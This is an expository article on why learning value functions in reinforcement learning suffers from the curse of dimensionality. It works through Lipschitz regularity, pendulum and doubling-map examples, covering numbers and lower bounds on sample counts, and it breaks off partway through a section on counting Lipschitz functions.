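# The curse of dimensionality in learning value functions

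## Value functions and what it means to learn one from samples

A value function assigns to each state of a system the total reward that a controller can expect to collect from then on. Robotics, operations research, economics and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions through trial and feedback) use value functions because a controller that has a good one can act well by looking a single step ahead. Computing a value function takes little computation when two or three numbers describe the state, but each additional number multiplies the computation needed. Richard Bellman, the mathematician who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s, named this growth the curse of dimensionality. Part of the curse may come from inefficient methods and part from the problem itself. To separate the two, theorists ask how many samples even the best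 method would need to learn a value function to a given accuracy, assuming only a limit on how steep the function can be.

### A pendulum and its value function

The state x of a rigid pendulum with a motor at its pivot consists of its angle θ from upright and its angular velocity ω. Every twentieth of a second, a controller picks a torque a, and the laws of motion, perhaps with a small random push from the air, produce the next state. The reward for each step is (1 + cos θ)/2, which is 1 when the pendulum is upright and 0 when it hangs straight down. The motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so a good controller has to swing it back and forth first, giving up some reward early to get more later.

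A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(x,a), and a transition rule that gives the probability distribution of the next state x′ for each state and action. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the present state and action. The pendulum's state must therefore include its velocity, because the angle alone does not determine where the pendulum will be a moment later.

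Attaching a second pendulum to the end of the first, and a third to the end of the second, adds one angle and one velocity to the state each time, so a chain of n links has 2n state coordinates. Similarly, according to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a robot arm with d joints usually has at least 2d state variables, which means at least fourteen for a typical arm with seven joints.

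A policy π is a rule that maps each state to an action. Its value function is the expected discounted sum of the rewards that follow,

V^π(x) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from state x,

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The quantity 1/(1−γ), here 100 steps or five seconds of pendulum time, is the effective horizon. Since each reward lies between 0 and 1, every value lies between 0 and 100, and a policy that holds the pendulum upright forever earns the full 100. The related function Q^π(x,a) is the expected sum when the controller applies torque a first and follows π afterwards. Q has the torque as an extra input, so it has three coordinates for one pendulum and 3n for n links with a motor at every joint. If the motor has only a few settings, the extra coordinates disappear, and there is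 one function of the state for each setting.

The Bellman equation ties the value of a state to the values of its successors:

V^π(x) = r(x, π(x)) + γ E[ V^π(x′) ].

The best achievable value function, V⋆, satisfies the same relation with a maximum over actions:

V⋆(x) = max over a of { r(x,a) + γ E[ V⋆(x′) ] }.

The expression in braces is Q⋆(x,a). A controller that has Q⋆ needs no model of the physics, because it can just pick the torque a that maximizes Q⋆(x,a).

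Value iteration uses the second equation to compute V⋆ by putting any guess for V⋆ into the right-hand side, taking the result as the next guess, and repeating. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard proof, for finite sets of states, that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If the first guess is between 0 and 1/(1−γ), the error after m rounds is at most γ^m/(1−γ). For the pendulum, 459 rounds bring this bound from 100 down to 1. The number of rounds depends on γ, not on how many links the pendulum has. The difficulty in high dimensions comes from the work within each round, where the computer has to store the guess and improve it at every state.

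### The critic

A learning controller usually cannot run this recursion exactly, so it keeps an estimate V̂ and corrects it from experience. The estimate is the critic. In an actor-critic method the critic works alongside an actor, which is the policy under improvement. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, writes both updates in terms of one number, the temporal-difference error

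δ = r + γV̂(x′) − V̂(x).

Suppose the critic estimates the value of the present state at 60 and that of the next state at 61.5, and the step between them earns a reward of 0.8. Then δ = 0.8 + 0.99 × 61.5 − 60, or about 1.7, which means the step turned out better than the critic predicted. The algorithm raises V̂ near x a little and makes the torque just applied a little more likely in that state. The standard convergence proof requires the critic to learn much faster than the actor, so that the actor learns from nearly converged estimates.

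Rawat describes the critic's job as a regression problem and the actor's as an optimization problem. Theorems about fitting functions to data are relevant to control because of the critic's regression problem. Unlike the targets in ordinary regression, though, the critic's target r + γV̂(x′) contains the critic's own estimate, so an error at one state affects the targets for the states that lead to it.

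### Steepness and error

A theorem about sample sizes has to fix where the function lives, how wild it may be and what counts as a small error.

The domain is compact, which for sets of real coordinates means closed and bounded. If the pendulum never turns faster than 8 radians per second in either direction, its states fill a 2π by 16 rectangle. Mathematicians usually rescale such a box to the unit cube [0,1]^d, where d is the number of coordinates.

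A function V is Lipschitz with constant L if |V(x) − V(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y, meaning that its values at two points never differ by more than L times the distance between them. With L = 20 on the unit square, two states 0.05 apart differ in value by at most 1. A Lipschitz function may have creases but no jumps. The pendulum's reward is Lipschitz with constant ½ per radian, but this does not guarantee that its value function is Lipschitz, which also depends on the dynamics and the discount factor. L depends on the units of the state, since rescaling the angle from a range of 2π radians to a side of length 1 multiplies the slope in that direction by 2π.

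A critic's worst-case error is its largest error at any state in the domain. Its average error is the squared error averaged over the distribution the samples come from, and the square root of that average is the number to compare with a target accuracy ε. A critic that is exact on 99% of the distribution and off by 10 on the remaining 1% has a worst-case error of 10, but the square root of its average error is 1.

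Worst-case error is a stricter measure than average error, but bounding it also limits how much value a policy based on the critic can lose. Rawat proves a bound due to Singh and Yee (1994): if a critic's worst-case error is ε, then the policy that acts greedily on it, always taking the action that looks best one step ahead, loses at most 2γε/(1−γ) in value at any state. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 198, so if a critic is accurate to within 0.1 everywhere, on the pendulum's scale of 0 to 100, the greedy policy loses less than 20 points. This bound is pessimistic, but a small average error alone guarantees no such limit, because the greedy policy may steer the pendulum into the 1% of states where the critic is wrong.

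### What counts as a sample

Papers that bound "the number of samples" differ in what they count as a sample, and whether a result applies to a given machine can depend on that definition.

Some bounds count queries to a known model. In each query, the method specifies a state and an action and receives the exact reward, or also specifies a next state and receives the exact probability density of reaching it. Rawat places a central result of Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989) in this setting. It also describes an engineer who has written down the pendulum's equations of motion, because she already knows the physics and only has computation left to do.

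Other bounds count noisy samples at points that the method chooses or that are drawn at random. In plain regression, a sample is a point x paired with the value V(x) plus a random error. For the pendulum, one could start the arm at 30 degrees with a velocity of 2, run the policy for a minute and add up the discounted rewards. If the air pushes the arm at random, the sum is a noisy estimate of V^π at that state. A version that needs less simulation per sample draws one step at a time from a generative model, which is a simulator that accepts any state and action and returns a random next state. For finite state sets, Belomestny and colleagues report that the number of simulator calls the best methods need grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs. If the states are the cells of a grid, the number of samples therefore grows with the number of cells, just as memory does.

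The least convenient data are transitions along one trajectory. The physics and the current policy determine which states the pendulum visits, and each transition starts where the previous one ended. A pendulum under a poor policy may spend an hour near the bottom and yield 72,000 transitions, nearly all alike and none near the upright position. Belomestny and colleagues regard the generative model as mainly of theoretical interest because a real agent cannot sample transitions from any state it likes. That is fair for learning on hardware, but it goes a little far in general, because much robot training takes place in physics simulators that a programmer can reset to any state.

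In the bounds they cite for Q-learning on a finite state set, the simulator setting has a factor of N, the number of state-action pairs. The trajectory setting replaces N with 1/p, where p is the long-run frequency of the rarest pair. The frequencies of the N pairs add up to 1, so p is at most 1/N and 1/p is at least N. The trajectory bound also has a term that grows with the mixing time, which is how long the starting state keeps affecting the distribution of later states.

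A simulator can always generate a trajectory by starting each call from the state the last call returned, so any lower bound on simulator calls also holds for trajectories. A lower bound on exact density queries does not automatically give a lower bound on simulator draws, because a query returns the exact density at one possible next state, while a draw is a random sample from the whole distribution.

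### Bellman's grid

Rawat traces the phrase "curse of dimensionality" to Bellman's 1957 book on dynamic programming. The obvious way to store a function of d variables is to mark k points along each axis and record a value for every combination, which takes k^d numbers. Bellman and Dreyfus (1959), in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, considered k = 100 on the computers of their day. The algorithm was extremely efficient with one state variable and feasible with two, but three required a million stored values, more than any machine could hold in fast memory. They aimed to trade computing time, which was expensive, for "additional memory capacity, which does not exist."

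A million values now take up eight megabytes. But with 101 points per axis, a single pendulum needs 10,201 values, two linked pendulums need more than 10^8, and three need more than 10^12. Storing the values for three takes several terabytes. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) puts the practical limit on standard hardware at about six state variables.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* uses value functions closely related to V, whose sign marks the states from which a controller can keep a system out of danger. Its five-variable example needs about 159 million grid nodes, even though it saves points where it can, with 122 on one axis and only 13 on another. Over nearly seventy years, better hardware has raised the limit for such grids from two state variables, enough to describe one pendulum, to about six, enough for three.

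Computing time is a limit as well as memory. Rawat tabulates how long one sweep (one round of value iteration over the whole grid) takes on a machine that performs a billion operations per second. The bus-engine model in the table comes from Rust (1987), in which a manager watches the mileage of an engine and decides when to replace it. The model of a fleet has one mileage per bus and a joint decision about all the engines.

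| Model | State variables | Grid states | Memory for V | One sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bus | 1 | 175 | 1.4 kB | 61 microseconds |
| Fleet of three | 3 | 5.4 million | 43 MB | 3 days |
| Fleet of five | 5 | 160 billion | 1.3 TB | 27 million years |

The last column assumes that every state can lead to every other, so the number of operations in a sweep is the number of actions times the square of the number of states. A pendulum without random pushes has only one successor for each state and torque. If it had as many grid points and actions as the five-bus fleet, a sweep would take about an hour and a half instead of 27 million years. It would still need a terabyte of memory, and the time would still grow exponentially, as k^d instead of k^(2d).

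Bellman and Dreyfus avoided the table by storing the coefficients of a polynomial instead of the values on a grid. In five dimensions, they counted 252 coefficients for a polynomial of degree 5 and 3,003 for one of degree 10, against 10^10 grid points. They tested the method only on a problem with one state variable, where it agreed with the grid method to within about 0.015 at the seven points they printed. The saving is useful only if a low-degree polynomial comes close to the value function, and the Bellman equation doesn't ensure that. For example, the pendulum's V⋆ typically has a crease where swinging left first and swinging right first are equally good, and polynomials fit creases poorly.

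A Lipschitz condition is a weaker and more believable assumption, since it allows V to have creases. It also limits the grid's error between grid points, because every state is close to a grid point and V cannot change much over a short distance. The constant L determines how large k has to be, but the number of grid points still grows exponentially with d. To prove that no method can avoid needing exponentially many samples, whether by using a neural network or by choosing sample points better, one has to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has invented. The proofs use covering numbers, which measure how many essentially different Lipschitz functions there are.

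## When a value function is Lipschitz, and how large the constant is

Bounds on the number of samples needed to learn a Lipschitz value function are useful only if the value functions of real systems are Lipschitz. Smooth rewards and smooth dynamics do not guarantee this. Even when a Lipschitz constant L exists, it can be so large that a bound containing it is of little use.

### Slope and bumps

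Continuity requires only that V(y) approach V(x) as y approaches x, however slowly. Hölder continuity sets a rate: |V(x) − V(y)| ≤ C‖x − y‖^α for some constant C and some exponent 0 < α ≤ 1. The Lipschitz condition is the case α = 1. The square root of x is Hölder with exponent ½ on the interval from 0 to 1, but it is not Lipschitz there because its slope is infinite at 0.

A function with a bounded derivative on the unit cube is Lipschitz, but a Lipschitz function need not be differentiable everywhere. For example, |x| is Lipschitz and has a kink at 0. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) points out that Lipschitz functions still have a derivative almost everywhere. A Hölder function with α below 1 may not have a derivative anywhere.

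The Lipschitz condition is weak because it limits a function's slope but not the number of bumps. With L = 20, a cone-shaped bump of height 1 needs a radius of 0.05, so it fits in a cube with sides of 0.1. The unit square can hold 100 such bumps, and the six-dimensional unit cube can hold a million. A Lipschitz function can include or omit each bump independently, so a sample on one gives no information about the others. Lower bumps can be narrower, and 100 bumps of height 0.1 fit along each axis.

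### Noise in the dynamics

Random dynamics can make a value function Lipschitz by averaging over nearby futures. Shah and Xie (2018), in *Q-learning with Nearest Neighbors*, assume a finite set of actions and rewards between 0 and R_max, with a mean reward that is Lipschitz in the state with constant M_r. They also assume that the next state y has a probability density p(y|x,a) that varies smoothly with x:

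|p(y|x,a) − p(y|x′,a)| ≤ W(y)‖x − x′‖, where the integral of W is at most M_p.

To see what follows, write the Bellman equation as

Q⋆(x,a) = r(x,a) + γ ∫ p(y|x,a) V⋆(y) dy

and move from x to x′. The reward changes by at most M_r‖x − x′‖. V⋆ lies between 0 and V_max = R_max/(1−γ), so the integral changes by at most V_max times the integral of |p(y|x,a) − p(y|x′,a)|, which is at most V_max M_p‖x − x′‖. For each action, then, Q⋆ has a Lipschitz constant of at most M_r + γV_max M_p. The argument uses no regularity of V⋆ at all. V⋆ could jump about wildly and one step of averaging would still smooth it.

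The constant can still be large. Suppose the state x is a single number, and the next state is x plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Moving x a short distance changes the next state's density by a total of about 80 times that distance. With γ = 0.99 and V_max = 100, the second term is about 7,900. This term is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. Without noise, the next state has no density, so this argument gives no bound. The pendulum can fail the condition even with noise. If the air gives it one random push per step, its possible next states lie along a curve in the plane of angle and velocity, so they have no density in that plane.

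### Dynamics that stretch distances

Deterministic systems need a different argument, based on how far apart one step can move two nearby states. The 1-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one into the other. If both outcomes are certain, it is the distance between them. Suppose that, under any given action, the next-state distributions from x and x′ are at most L_P‖x − x′‖ apart in this distance.

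If V has Lipschitz constant L, its expected value one step ahead has a constant of at most L_P L. One round of value iteration therefore produces a function with a constant of at most L_r + γL_P L, where L_r is the constant of the reward. Starting from V = 0, the rounds give

L_r, then L_r(1 + γL_P), then L_r(1 + γL_P + (γL_P)²), and so on.

If γL_P is below 1, the bounds on the Lipschitz constant converge to L_r/(1 − γL_P). If it is 1 or more, they grow without limit and the argument gives no finite Lipschitz constant. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) uses the condition γL_P < 1 for V⋆.

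A frictionless pendulum with a weight on a one-metre rod violates the condition γL_P < 1. In each time step of a twentieth of a second, gravity makes a small tilt from upright grow by a factor of about 1.17, and no change of units removes that factor. At γ = 0.99, γL_P is therefore at least 1.16. Meeting the condition would require γ below 0.86, which gives an effective horizon of seven steps, or a third of a second. With so short a horizon, the discounted reward for reaching upright would be too small to justify swinging the pendulum up.

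A finer time step does not help. *On the Stability of Lipschitz Continuous Control Problems* (Cho and Kim, 2024) gives the corresponding condition in continuous time, which is that the discount rate must exceed the Lipschitz constant of the equations of motion. A discount factor of 0.99 per twentieth of a second is a discount rate of 0.2 per second, but the tilt grows at 3.1 per second, so the condition is not met.

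Cho and Kim mainly study a controller that cannot change its action faster than some rate K, as with a real motor. The value function then depends on the current action as well as the state, so its input has more dimensions. Under their condition on the discount rate, the slope in the state has a bound that does not depend on K. The slope in the action is at most a constant divided by K, because a fast controller can soon undo a bad starting action. Raising the limit from K to K + k raises the value by at most a constant times k/(K + k), so a designer who guesses K somewhat wrongly changes the value only a little. As K grows, the value converges to that of the problem with no rate limit.

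For a fixed policy, some ways of doing the calculation give better results than others. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) requires γ(L_P^s + L_π L_P^a) < 1, where L_P^s and L_P^a measure how much the dynamics stretch differences in state and in action, and L_π is the Lipschitz constant of the policy. This condition ignores the stabilizing effect of feedback. A policy that balances the pendulum pulls nearby states together, yet its reaction to the tilt only increases the left-hand side. Harder and Peitz (2024), in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*, treat the policy and the physics as one system and measure how much that system stretches differences in state, so a balancing policy can satisfy their condition.

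### The doubling map

When γL_P exceeds 1, the value function can really lose its Lipschitz constant. Let the state be a point x on a circle of circumference 1, and let each step double it, x → 2x, dropping whole turns. There are no choices and no noise. The value function is

V(x) = r(x) + γr(2x) + γ²r(4x) + … = Σ γ^t r(2^t x).

Take γ = 0.9 and two states a small distance δ apart. Their distance doubles each step, so it reaches the size of the circle after about n = log₂(1/δ) steps. Until then, the differences in reward are at most proportional to δ, 1.8δ, 1.8²δ and so on, and their sum is of order 1.8^n δ, which equals 0.9^n. After that the two trajectories are unrelated, and what remains of the sum is again of order 0.9^n. In terms of δ,

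0.9^n = δ^(ln(1/0.9)/ln 2) ≈ δ^0.15.

V is therefore Hölder with exponent 0.15. Two states must be about 96 times closer together to halve the bound on the difference between their values. With the reward (1 + cos 2πx)/2, V is, up to a constant and a scale factor, a Weierstrass function, the classic example of a continuous function with no derivative at any point. Some rewards do give a smooth V. For instance, r(x) = cos 2πx − 0.9 cos 4πx gives V(x) = cos 2πx because the later terms cancel, but this is a coincidence, and a small change in the reward destroys it.

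*Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control* (Wang and Blanchet, 2026) gives a version whose value function has a closed form. The state x lies between 0 and 1 and doubles at each step until it reaches 1, where it stays. The reward is zero up to ½ and x^α − γ beyond it, with γ = 2^(−α). The value function is then x^α. For γ = 0.9, α is again 0.15, and the value rises from zero at x = 0 to 35% of its maximum at x = 0.001.

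For a fixed policy, Harder and Peitz prove that if one step stretches distances by at most a factor L, the value function has a Lipschitz constant proportional to 1/(1 − γL) when γL is below 1, and is Hölder with exponent ln(1/γ)/ln L when γL is above 1. They construct continuous-time systems that attain this bound exactly, so improving it requires knowing more about the system. Wang and colleagues replace the worst single step with the maximal Lyapunov exponent λ, the long-run average rate at which nearby trajectories separate. The threshold becomes λ = ln(1/γ), or about 0.01 per step at γ = 0.99, so even a small positive λ can exceed it. According to *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025), λ is typically positive in many continuous-control environments.

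The pendulum's V⋆ is continuous but can have infinite slope at a state. Suppose the air is still and the motor can just hold the arm at 30 degrees from upright. If the arm starts at rest at that angle, full torque keeps it there forever, and the state's value is about 93 points. If it starts slightly further out, by δ radians, full torque only delays the fall. The gap grows by about 16% per step, so the arm falls after roughly ln(1/δ)/0.146 steps. Falling and swinging round again loses several points, and discounting over the delay multiplies this loss by about δ^0.07. When δ is one millionth of a radian, the discounted loss is still almost 40% of the full loss.

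Harder and Peitz show that adding Gaussian noise to every coordinate at every step makes the value of a fixed policy differentiable, even for chaotic systems, though the slope can be as large as V_max divided by the size of the noise, up to a constant. Wang and Blanchet get a similar effect by planning for the worst case when an adversary can move the next-state distribution by up to a Wasserstein distance ρ. The resulting value function is locally Lipschitz for every positive ρ, with a bound on its constant that grows as 1/ρ when ρ shrinks. An adversary limited by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on probabilities but not on distances, would change nothing in their example, because it cannot move an outcome that has probability one.

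### Growth with the horizon

Many papers on learning replace discounting with a fixed number of steps H. The value function is then a finite sum, so it is always Lipschitz when the rewards and dynamics are, but its constant can be very large. *Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) works backwards from the last step to bound the constant at the first step by L_r(1 + L_P + … + L_P^(H−1)). For the pendulum, where L_P is 1.17, this bound is tens of millions times L_r over five seconds of motion. *Adaptive Discretization for Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (2019) compares the same geometric sum with the result for smoothly varying transition probabilities, where the constant grows only in proportion to H.

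A large upper bound on L does not prove that learning is hard. Maran, Metelli and colleagues (2024), in *Projection by Convolution*, prove it with a construction that hides a steep function inside gentle dynamics. In their decision process, only the first two actions matter:

1. The first action becomes the second state.
2. A function f of the second state and second action, plus noise, determines the first coordinate of the third state. Both f and the noise are scaled down by a factor of about L_P^(H−2), so this step is gentle.
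3. Every later step multiplies the state by L_P, whatever the controller does.
4. The only reward comes at the end and equals the first coordinate of the state.

By the end, the dynamics have blown f back up to full size. To act well, a learner has to find the maximum of a function with a Lipschitz constant of about L_P^(H−2) from noisy evaluations. Looking at the third state directly does not help, because the noise there is as small, relative to f, as it is at the end. Finding the maximum of an unknown function with constant L in d dimensions takes on the order of L^d ε^(−d−2) samples, so the decision process needs at least on the order of

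L_P^(d(H−2)) ε^(−d−2)

samples, where d counts state and action coordinates together. For L_P = 2 and d = 6, each extra step of the horizon multiplies the requirement by 64. The result holds even for a learner with a simulator that it can query at any state.

The theorem concerns undiscounted problems whose dynamics may change from step to step. With discounting, each step would multiply the slope by γL_P instead of L_P, so the slope would stop growing if γL_P were below 1. The theorem does not contradict the bound that is linear in H, because a transition that multiplies the state by L_P is deterministic and so has no density.

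Maran and colleagues add that several published bounds look polynomial in H only because they include a factor exponential in H in a constant. Long, Li and Wu (2026), in *Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels*, assume L_P < 1, which keeps the constant below L_r/(1 − L_P) for any horizon, and explain that it would otherwise be exponential in H. But with L_P < 1, any two states move closer together whenever they receive the same action, which excludes unstable systems such as the upright pendulum.

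### Ties, impacts and obstacles

A robot's dynamics or best action can also change abruptly. The mildest case is a tie between two manoeuvres, which causes the crease in the pendulum's V⋆. The maximum of two functions cannot change by more than the function that changes most, so if each manoeuvre's value has Lipschitz constant L, the larger of the two does too, and V⋆ cannot jump at the tie.

The policy does jump where two actions tie, and this matters when a critic evaluates an imperfect policy. Suppose the policy switches from left to right at a state where left is worth 60 and right is worth 55. Its value function then drops by 5 at the switch. So V⋆ can be Lipschitz even when the value functions a critic must learn before reaching it are discontinuous.

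Impacts break the Lipschitz condition on the dynamics. Suppose two balls are falling at 3 metres per second, and one hits the floor just before the end of a time step and the other just after. Their states were almost identical at the start of the step, but at the end one ball is moving up and the other down, so L_P is infinite. V may still be continuous, as it is when the reward depends only on height, because the second ball bounces an instant later and the two trajectories come together again. But if a small difference in state determines whether a robot's hand catches the edge of a table or just clears it, the trajectories can separate permanently, and V can jump. Simulators often replace rigid contact with stiff springs, which makes L_P finite but very large.

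Obstacles and targets can create jumps even when the dynamics are linear. Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, consider a state on a line that obeys

x_{t+1} = 1.01x_t + 0.01(u_t + d_t),

where the control u lies between −1 and 1 and a hostile disturbance d between −0.5 and 0.5. The controller must bring x below −1 without letting it fall to −2. From any state between −2 and 0.5 it can, and from 0.5 upwards the drift and the disturbance together cancel its best effort. The usual value function for such problems records the best safety margin that the controller can achieve, with a negative number for failure. At 0.5 it drops from about 0.5 to −1.5.

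### Choosing the discount factor

Li and colleagues remove the jump by discounting the margins. A trajectory that reaches the target at step t scores the smaller of γ^t times its margin inside the target and the smallest discounted margin to the obstacles along the way. States just below 0.5 take a very long time to reach the target, so their scores shrink towards zero, which is also the score at 0.5 and above. If one step stretches distances by at most a factor of L_f, the new value function is Lipschitz whenever γL_f < 1. In the example L_f is 1.01, so any γ below 0.990 satisfies this condition. The Lipschitz constant of the value function is the larger of the two margin functions' constants. It doesn't include the factor 1/(1 − γL_f) because the score depends on margins at individual steps, not on a sum over time.

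The choice of γ is almost unrestricted because only the sign of the value matters. A positive margin stays positive after discounting, so in exact arithmetic the value function marks the same safe states for every γ between 0 and 1. With an ordinary sum of rewards, however, lowering γ to 0.86 to make the pendulum's value function Lipschitz would change which behaviour is best.

A small γ still causes problems in practice. At γ = 0.95, a trajectory that needs 100 steps keeps only 0.6% of its margin, and a network's approximation error can easily make that negative. Li and colleagues found that small discount factors gave overly cautious safe sets, while large ones brought discontinuities back and destabilized learning. They chose 0.95 for a drone race with 12 state variables and a highway manoeuvre with 10, and the training error fell quickly when γ was small enough for the Lipschitz guarantee.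 Even with the guarantee, the learned function was inaccurate, and 89% of the simulated drone starts it marked as safe succeeded. Li and colleagues added a separate check that certified a smaller set, in which all the sampled starts succeeded.

### What a large constant costs

To keep the error between grid points below ε, the grid spacing must be proportional to ε/L, so the number of points is proportional to (L/ε)^d. Later bounds on the number of samples contain the same factor L^d. Doubling L doubles this factor for one state variable and multiplies it by 64 for six. With six variables and ε = 1, a constant of 20 gives (L/ε)^d = 64 million, and the constant of 7,900 from the example with Gaussian noise gives 2 × 10^23. If V is only Hölder with exponent α, the exponent in the number of points rises from d to d/α, so at α = 0.15 two state variables require about as many points as thirteen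 would for a Lipschitz function.

A single Lipschitz constant overstates the number of grid points needed when V is steep along only one axis. A grid can have finer spacing along that axis alone, which replaces L^d with a product of slopes, one per coordinate. With a slope of 7,900 along one axis and 20 along the other five, the count is 25 billion. That is far less than the 2 × 10^23 from a single constant, but it still grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

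## Covering numbers, packing numbers and the count of Lipschitz functions

Mathematicians measure the size of a set by how many balls it takes to cover it and by how many well-separated points fit inside it. They apply both measures to the set of states and to the set of possible value functions to prove that no method can do much better than a grid.

### Covering and packing

A ball of radius r contains every point within distance r of its centre. The covering number N(A, r) is the smallest number of balls of radius r that cover a set A. The packing number M(A, r) is the largest number of points in A that are all at least r apart. For the interval from 0 to 1 with r = 0.1, the covering number is 5, with balls centred at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the packing number is 11, with points at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.

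Lanthaler (2024), in *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators*, links the two numbers by

M(A, 3r) ≤ N(A, r) ≤ M(A, r).

For the right-hand inequality, take a largest packing at distance r. Every point of A is within r of some member, since otherwise that point could be added to the packing, so the balls of radius r around the members cover A. For the left-hand inequality, two points in the same ball of radius r are at most 2r apart, so each ball contains at most one of a set of points that are at least 3r apart. A cover therefore needs at least as many balls as there are points in the set. Any factor above 2 would work as well as 3.

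Comparing volumes gives the size of both numbers for the unit cube. Let c_d be the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, so that a ball of radius r has volume c_d r^d. Balls that cover the cube must have a total volume of at least 1, which gives N ≥ 1/(c_d r^d). For an upper bound, take a largest packing at distance r and put a ball of radius r/2 around each of its points. These balls can touch but not overlap, and they all lie inside a slightly larger cube with sides of 1 + r. Their total volume is therefore at most (1 + r)^d. Putting the two bounds together,

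1/(c_d r^d) ≤ N ≤ M ≤ (2 + 2r)^d/(c_d r^d).

As r shrinks, the covering and packing numbers both grow as (1/r)^d, up to a factor that depends on d. *Higher Order Lipschitz Sandwich Theorems* (2024) uses the packing part of this argument to bound how many points in the cube are enough to determine a smooth function to within ε from its values at those points.

### Euclidean and coordinate-wise distance

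The coordinate-wise distance between two points is their largest difference in any coordinate. A ball of radius r in this distance is a cube with side length 2r, and cubes fit together without gaps. If 1/(2r) is a whole number, (1/(2r))^d balls fill the d-dimensional unit cube exactly, and fewer cannot cover it because their total volume would be too small. *Lipschitz widths* (2021) divides the cube [−1,1]^n into 2^(kn) such balls.

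Euclidean balls must overlap to cover the unit cube without gaps. One way to do this is to cut the cube into small cubes and draw a ball around each. A ball around a cube of side s has radius s√d/2, as *Complexity Regularization and Local Metric Entropy* (2016) notes in a similar calculation, so this takes about (√d/(2r))^d balls of radius r. The factor √d is at least partly unavoidable, because Euclidean balls have little volume in high dimensions. A Euclidean ball of radius 1 has a volume of 2.55 in ten dimensions and 0.026 in twenty, whereas a coordinate-wise ball of the same radius has a volume of 1,024 and about a million. With r = 0.1 in ten dimensions, the volume bound gives a minimum of 3.9 billion Euclidean balls, compared with 9.8 million coordinate-wise ones.

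The choice of distance also changes the meaning of L. For a differentiable function, a coordinate-wise constant of L limits the sum of the absolute slopes along the d axes, while a Euclidean constant of L limits only the square root of the sum of their squares. Every function that meets the coordinate-wise condition therefore meets the Euclidean one with the same L, so a lower bound on the number of samples needed for the coordinate-wise class also holds for the Euclidean class. The calculations below use coordinate-wise distance because it gives exact counts.

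### Exact samples and a hidden bump

Suppose a method is given L and can obtain the exact value V(x) at any points it chooses. Let k = L/(2ε), assumed for simplicity to be a whole number. The method can cut the unit cube into k^d small cubes with sides of 1/k, sample V at their centres, and use each centre's value throughout its cube. Every state is within 1/(2k) of a centre, so the error is at most L/(2k) = ε.

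With fewer than k^d samples, at least one of the small cubes has no sample in its interior. Let z be the centre of that cube, and define the hat function

ψ(x) = max(ε − L‖x − z‖, 0).

The function ψ has height ε at z, slopes down at rate L and reaches zero at the faces of the small cube. Every sample returns 0 whether V is ψ or −ψ, so the method produces the same estimate in both cases. But the two functions differ by 2ε at z, so the estimate is wrong by at least ε for at least one of them. Therefore, no method with fewer than k^d samples can guarantee an error below ε.

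The covering number makes this result exact for any distance and any compact domain A. The smallest number of exact samples that guarantees an error of at most ε is N(A, ε/L). If the balls of radius ε/L around the samples cover A, the value at the nearest sample is always within ε of the true value. If the balls miss a point z, a hat centred at z can rise above ε and still be zero at every sample.

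With L = 1, V varies by at most 1 over the cube, and an error of 0.1 is a tenth of that range. On the pendulum's scale of 0 to 100, this corresponds to L = 100 and an error of 10 points. The table gives the number of exact samples needed for L = 1.

| System | State variables | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pendulum | 2 | 4 | 25 | 100 |
| Three links | 6 | 64 | 15,625 | 1 million |
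| Five links | 10 | 1,024 | 9.8 million | 10 billion |
| Arm with seven joints | 14 | 16,384 | 6.1 billion | 10^14 |
| Ten links | 20 | 1 million | 10^14 | 10^20 |

A simulator that returned a million exact values per second would take about ten seconds to produce the 9.8 million samples needed at d = 10, but about three years to produce the 10^14 needed at d = 20. Halving ε multiplies the number of samples by 2^d, which is about a million at d = 20.

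The argument applies however the method turns samples into an estimate, so it covers neural networks as well as tables. Choosing each point based on earlier answers does not help. If the bump is in a cube that the method does not sample when run on the zero function, the method receives the same answers as it did for the zero function and therefore samples the same points.

Sampling at random reduces the number of samples needed by at most a constant factor. Suppose the function has a bump of random sign in one of the k^d cubes, chosen at random. A method with n samples finds the bump with probability at most n/k^d, and if it misses, its estimate is wrong by at least ε with probability at least one half. To fail with probability below 10%, the method therefore needs at least 0.8k^d samples.

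The worst case is when all the samples return the same value. By contrast, if a function of one variable is 0 at x = 0 and L at x = 1, the Lipschitz condition forces it to be Lx in between, so two samples determine it. A method can use such samples when they occur, but it cannot rely on them to guarantee a small error in advance.

Any Lipschitz function V with values between 0 and 1/(1−γ) is the value function of some system, such as one whose state never changes and which gives a reward of (1−γ)V(x) at each step. Value functions can therefore have hidden bumps, and ruling them out requires some knowledge of the dynamics or the reward in addition to the Lipschitz constant of V.

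### Counting Lipschitz functions

The bump argument uses one hidden bump at a time, but putting a bump in every cell shows how many different functions the Lipschitz condition allows. We again divide the unit cube into k^d cells and give each cell a hat of height L/(2k) that points either up or down. The hats meet at zero on the faces of the cells, so every such function is still Lipschitz with constant L. With two choices for each cell, there are 2^(k^d) functions, and any two of them differ by L/k at the centre of some cell.

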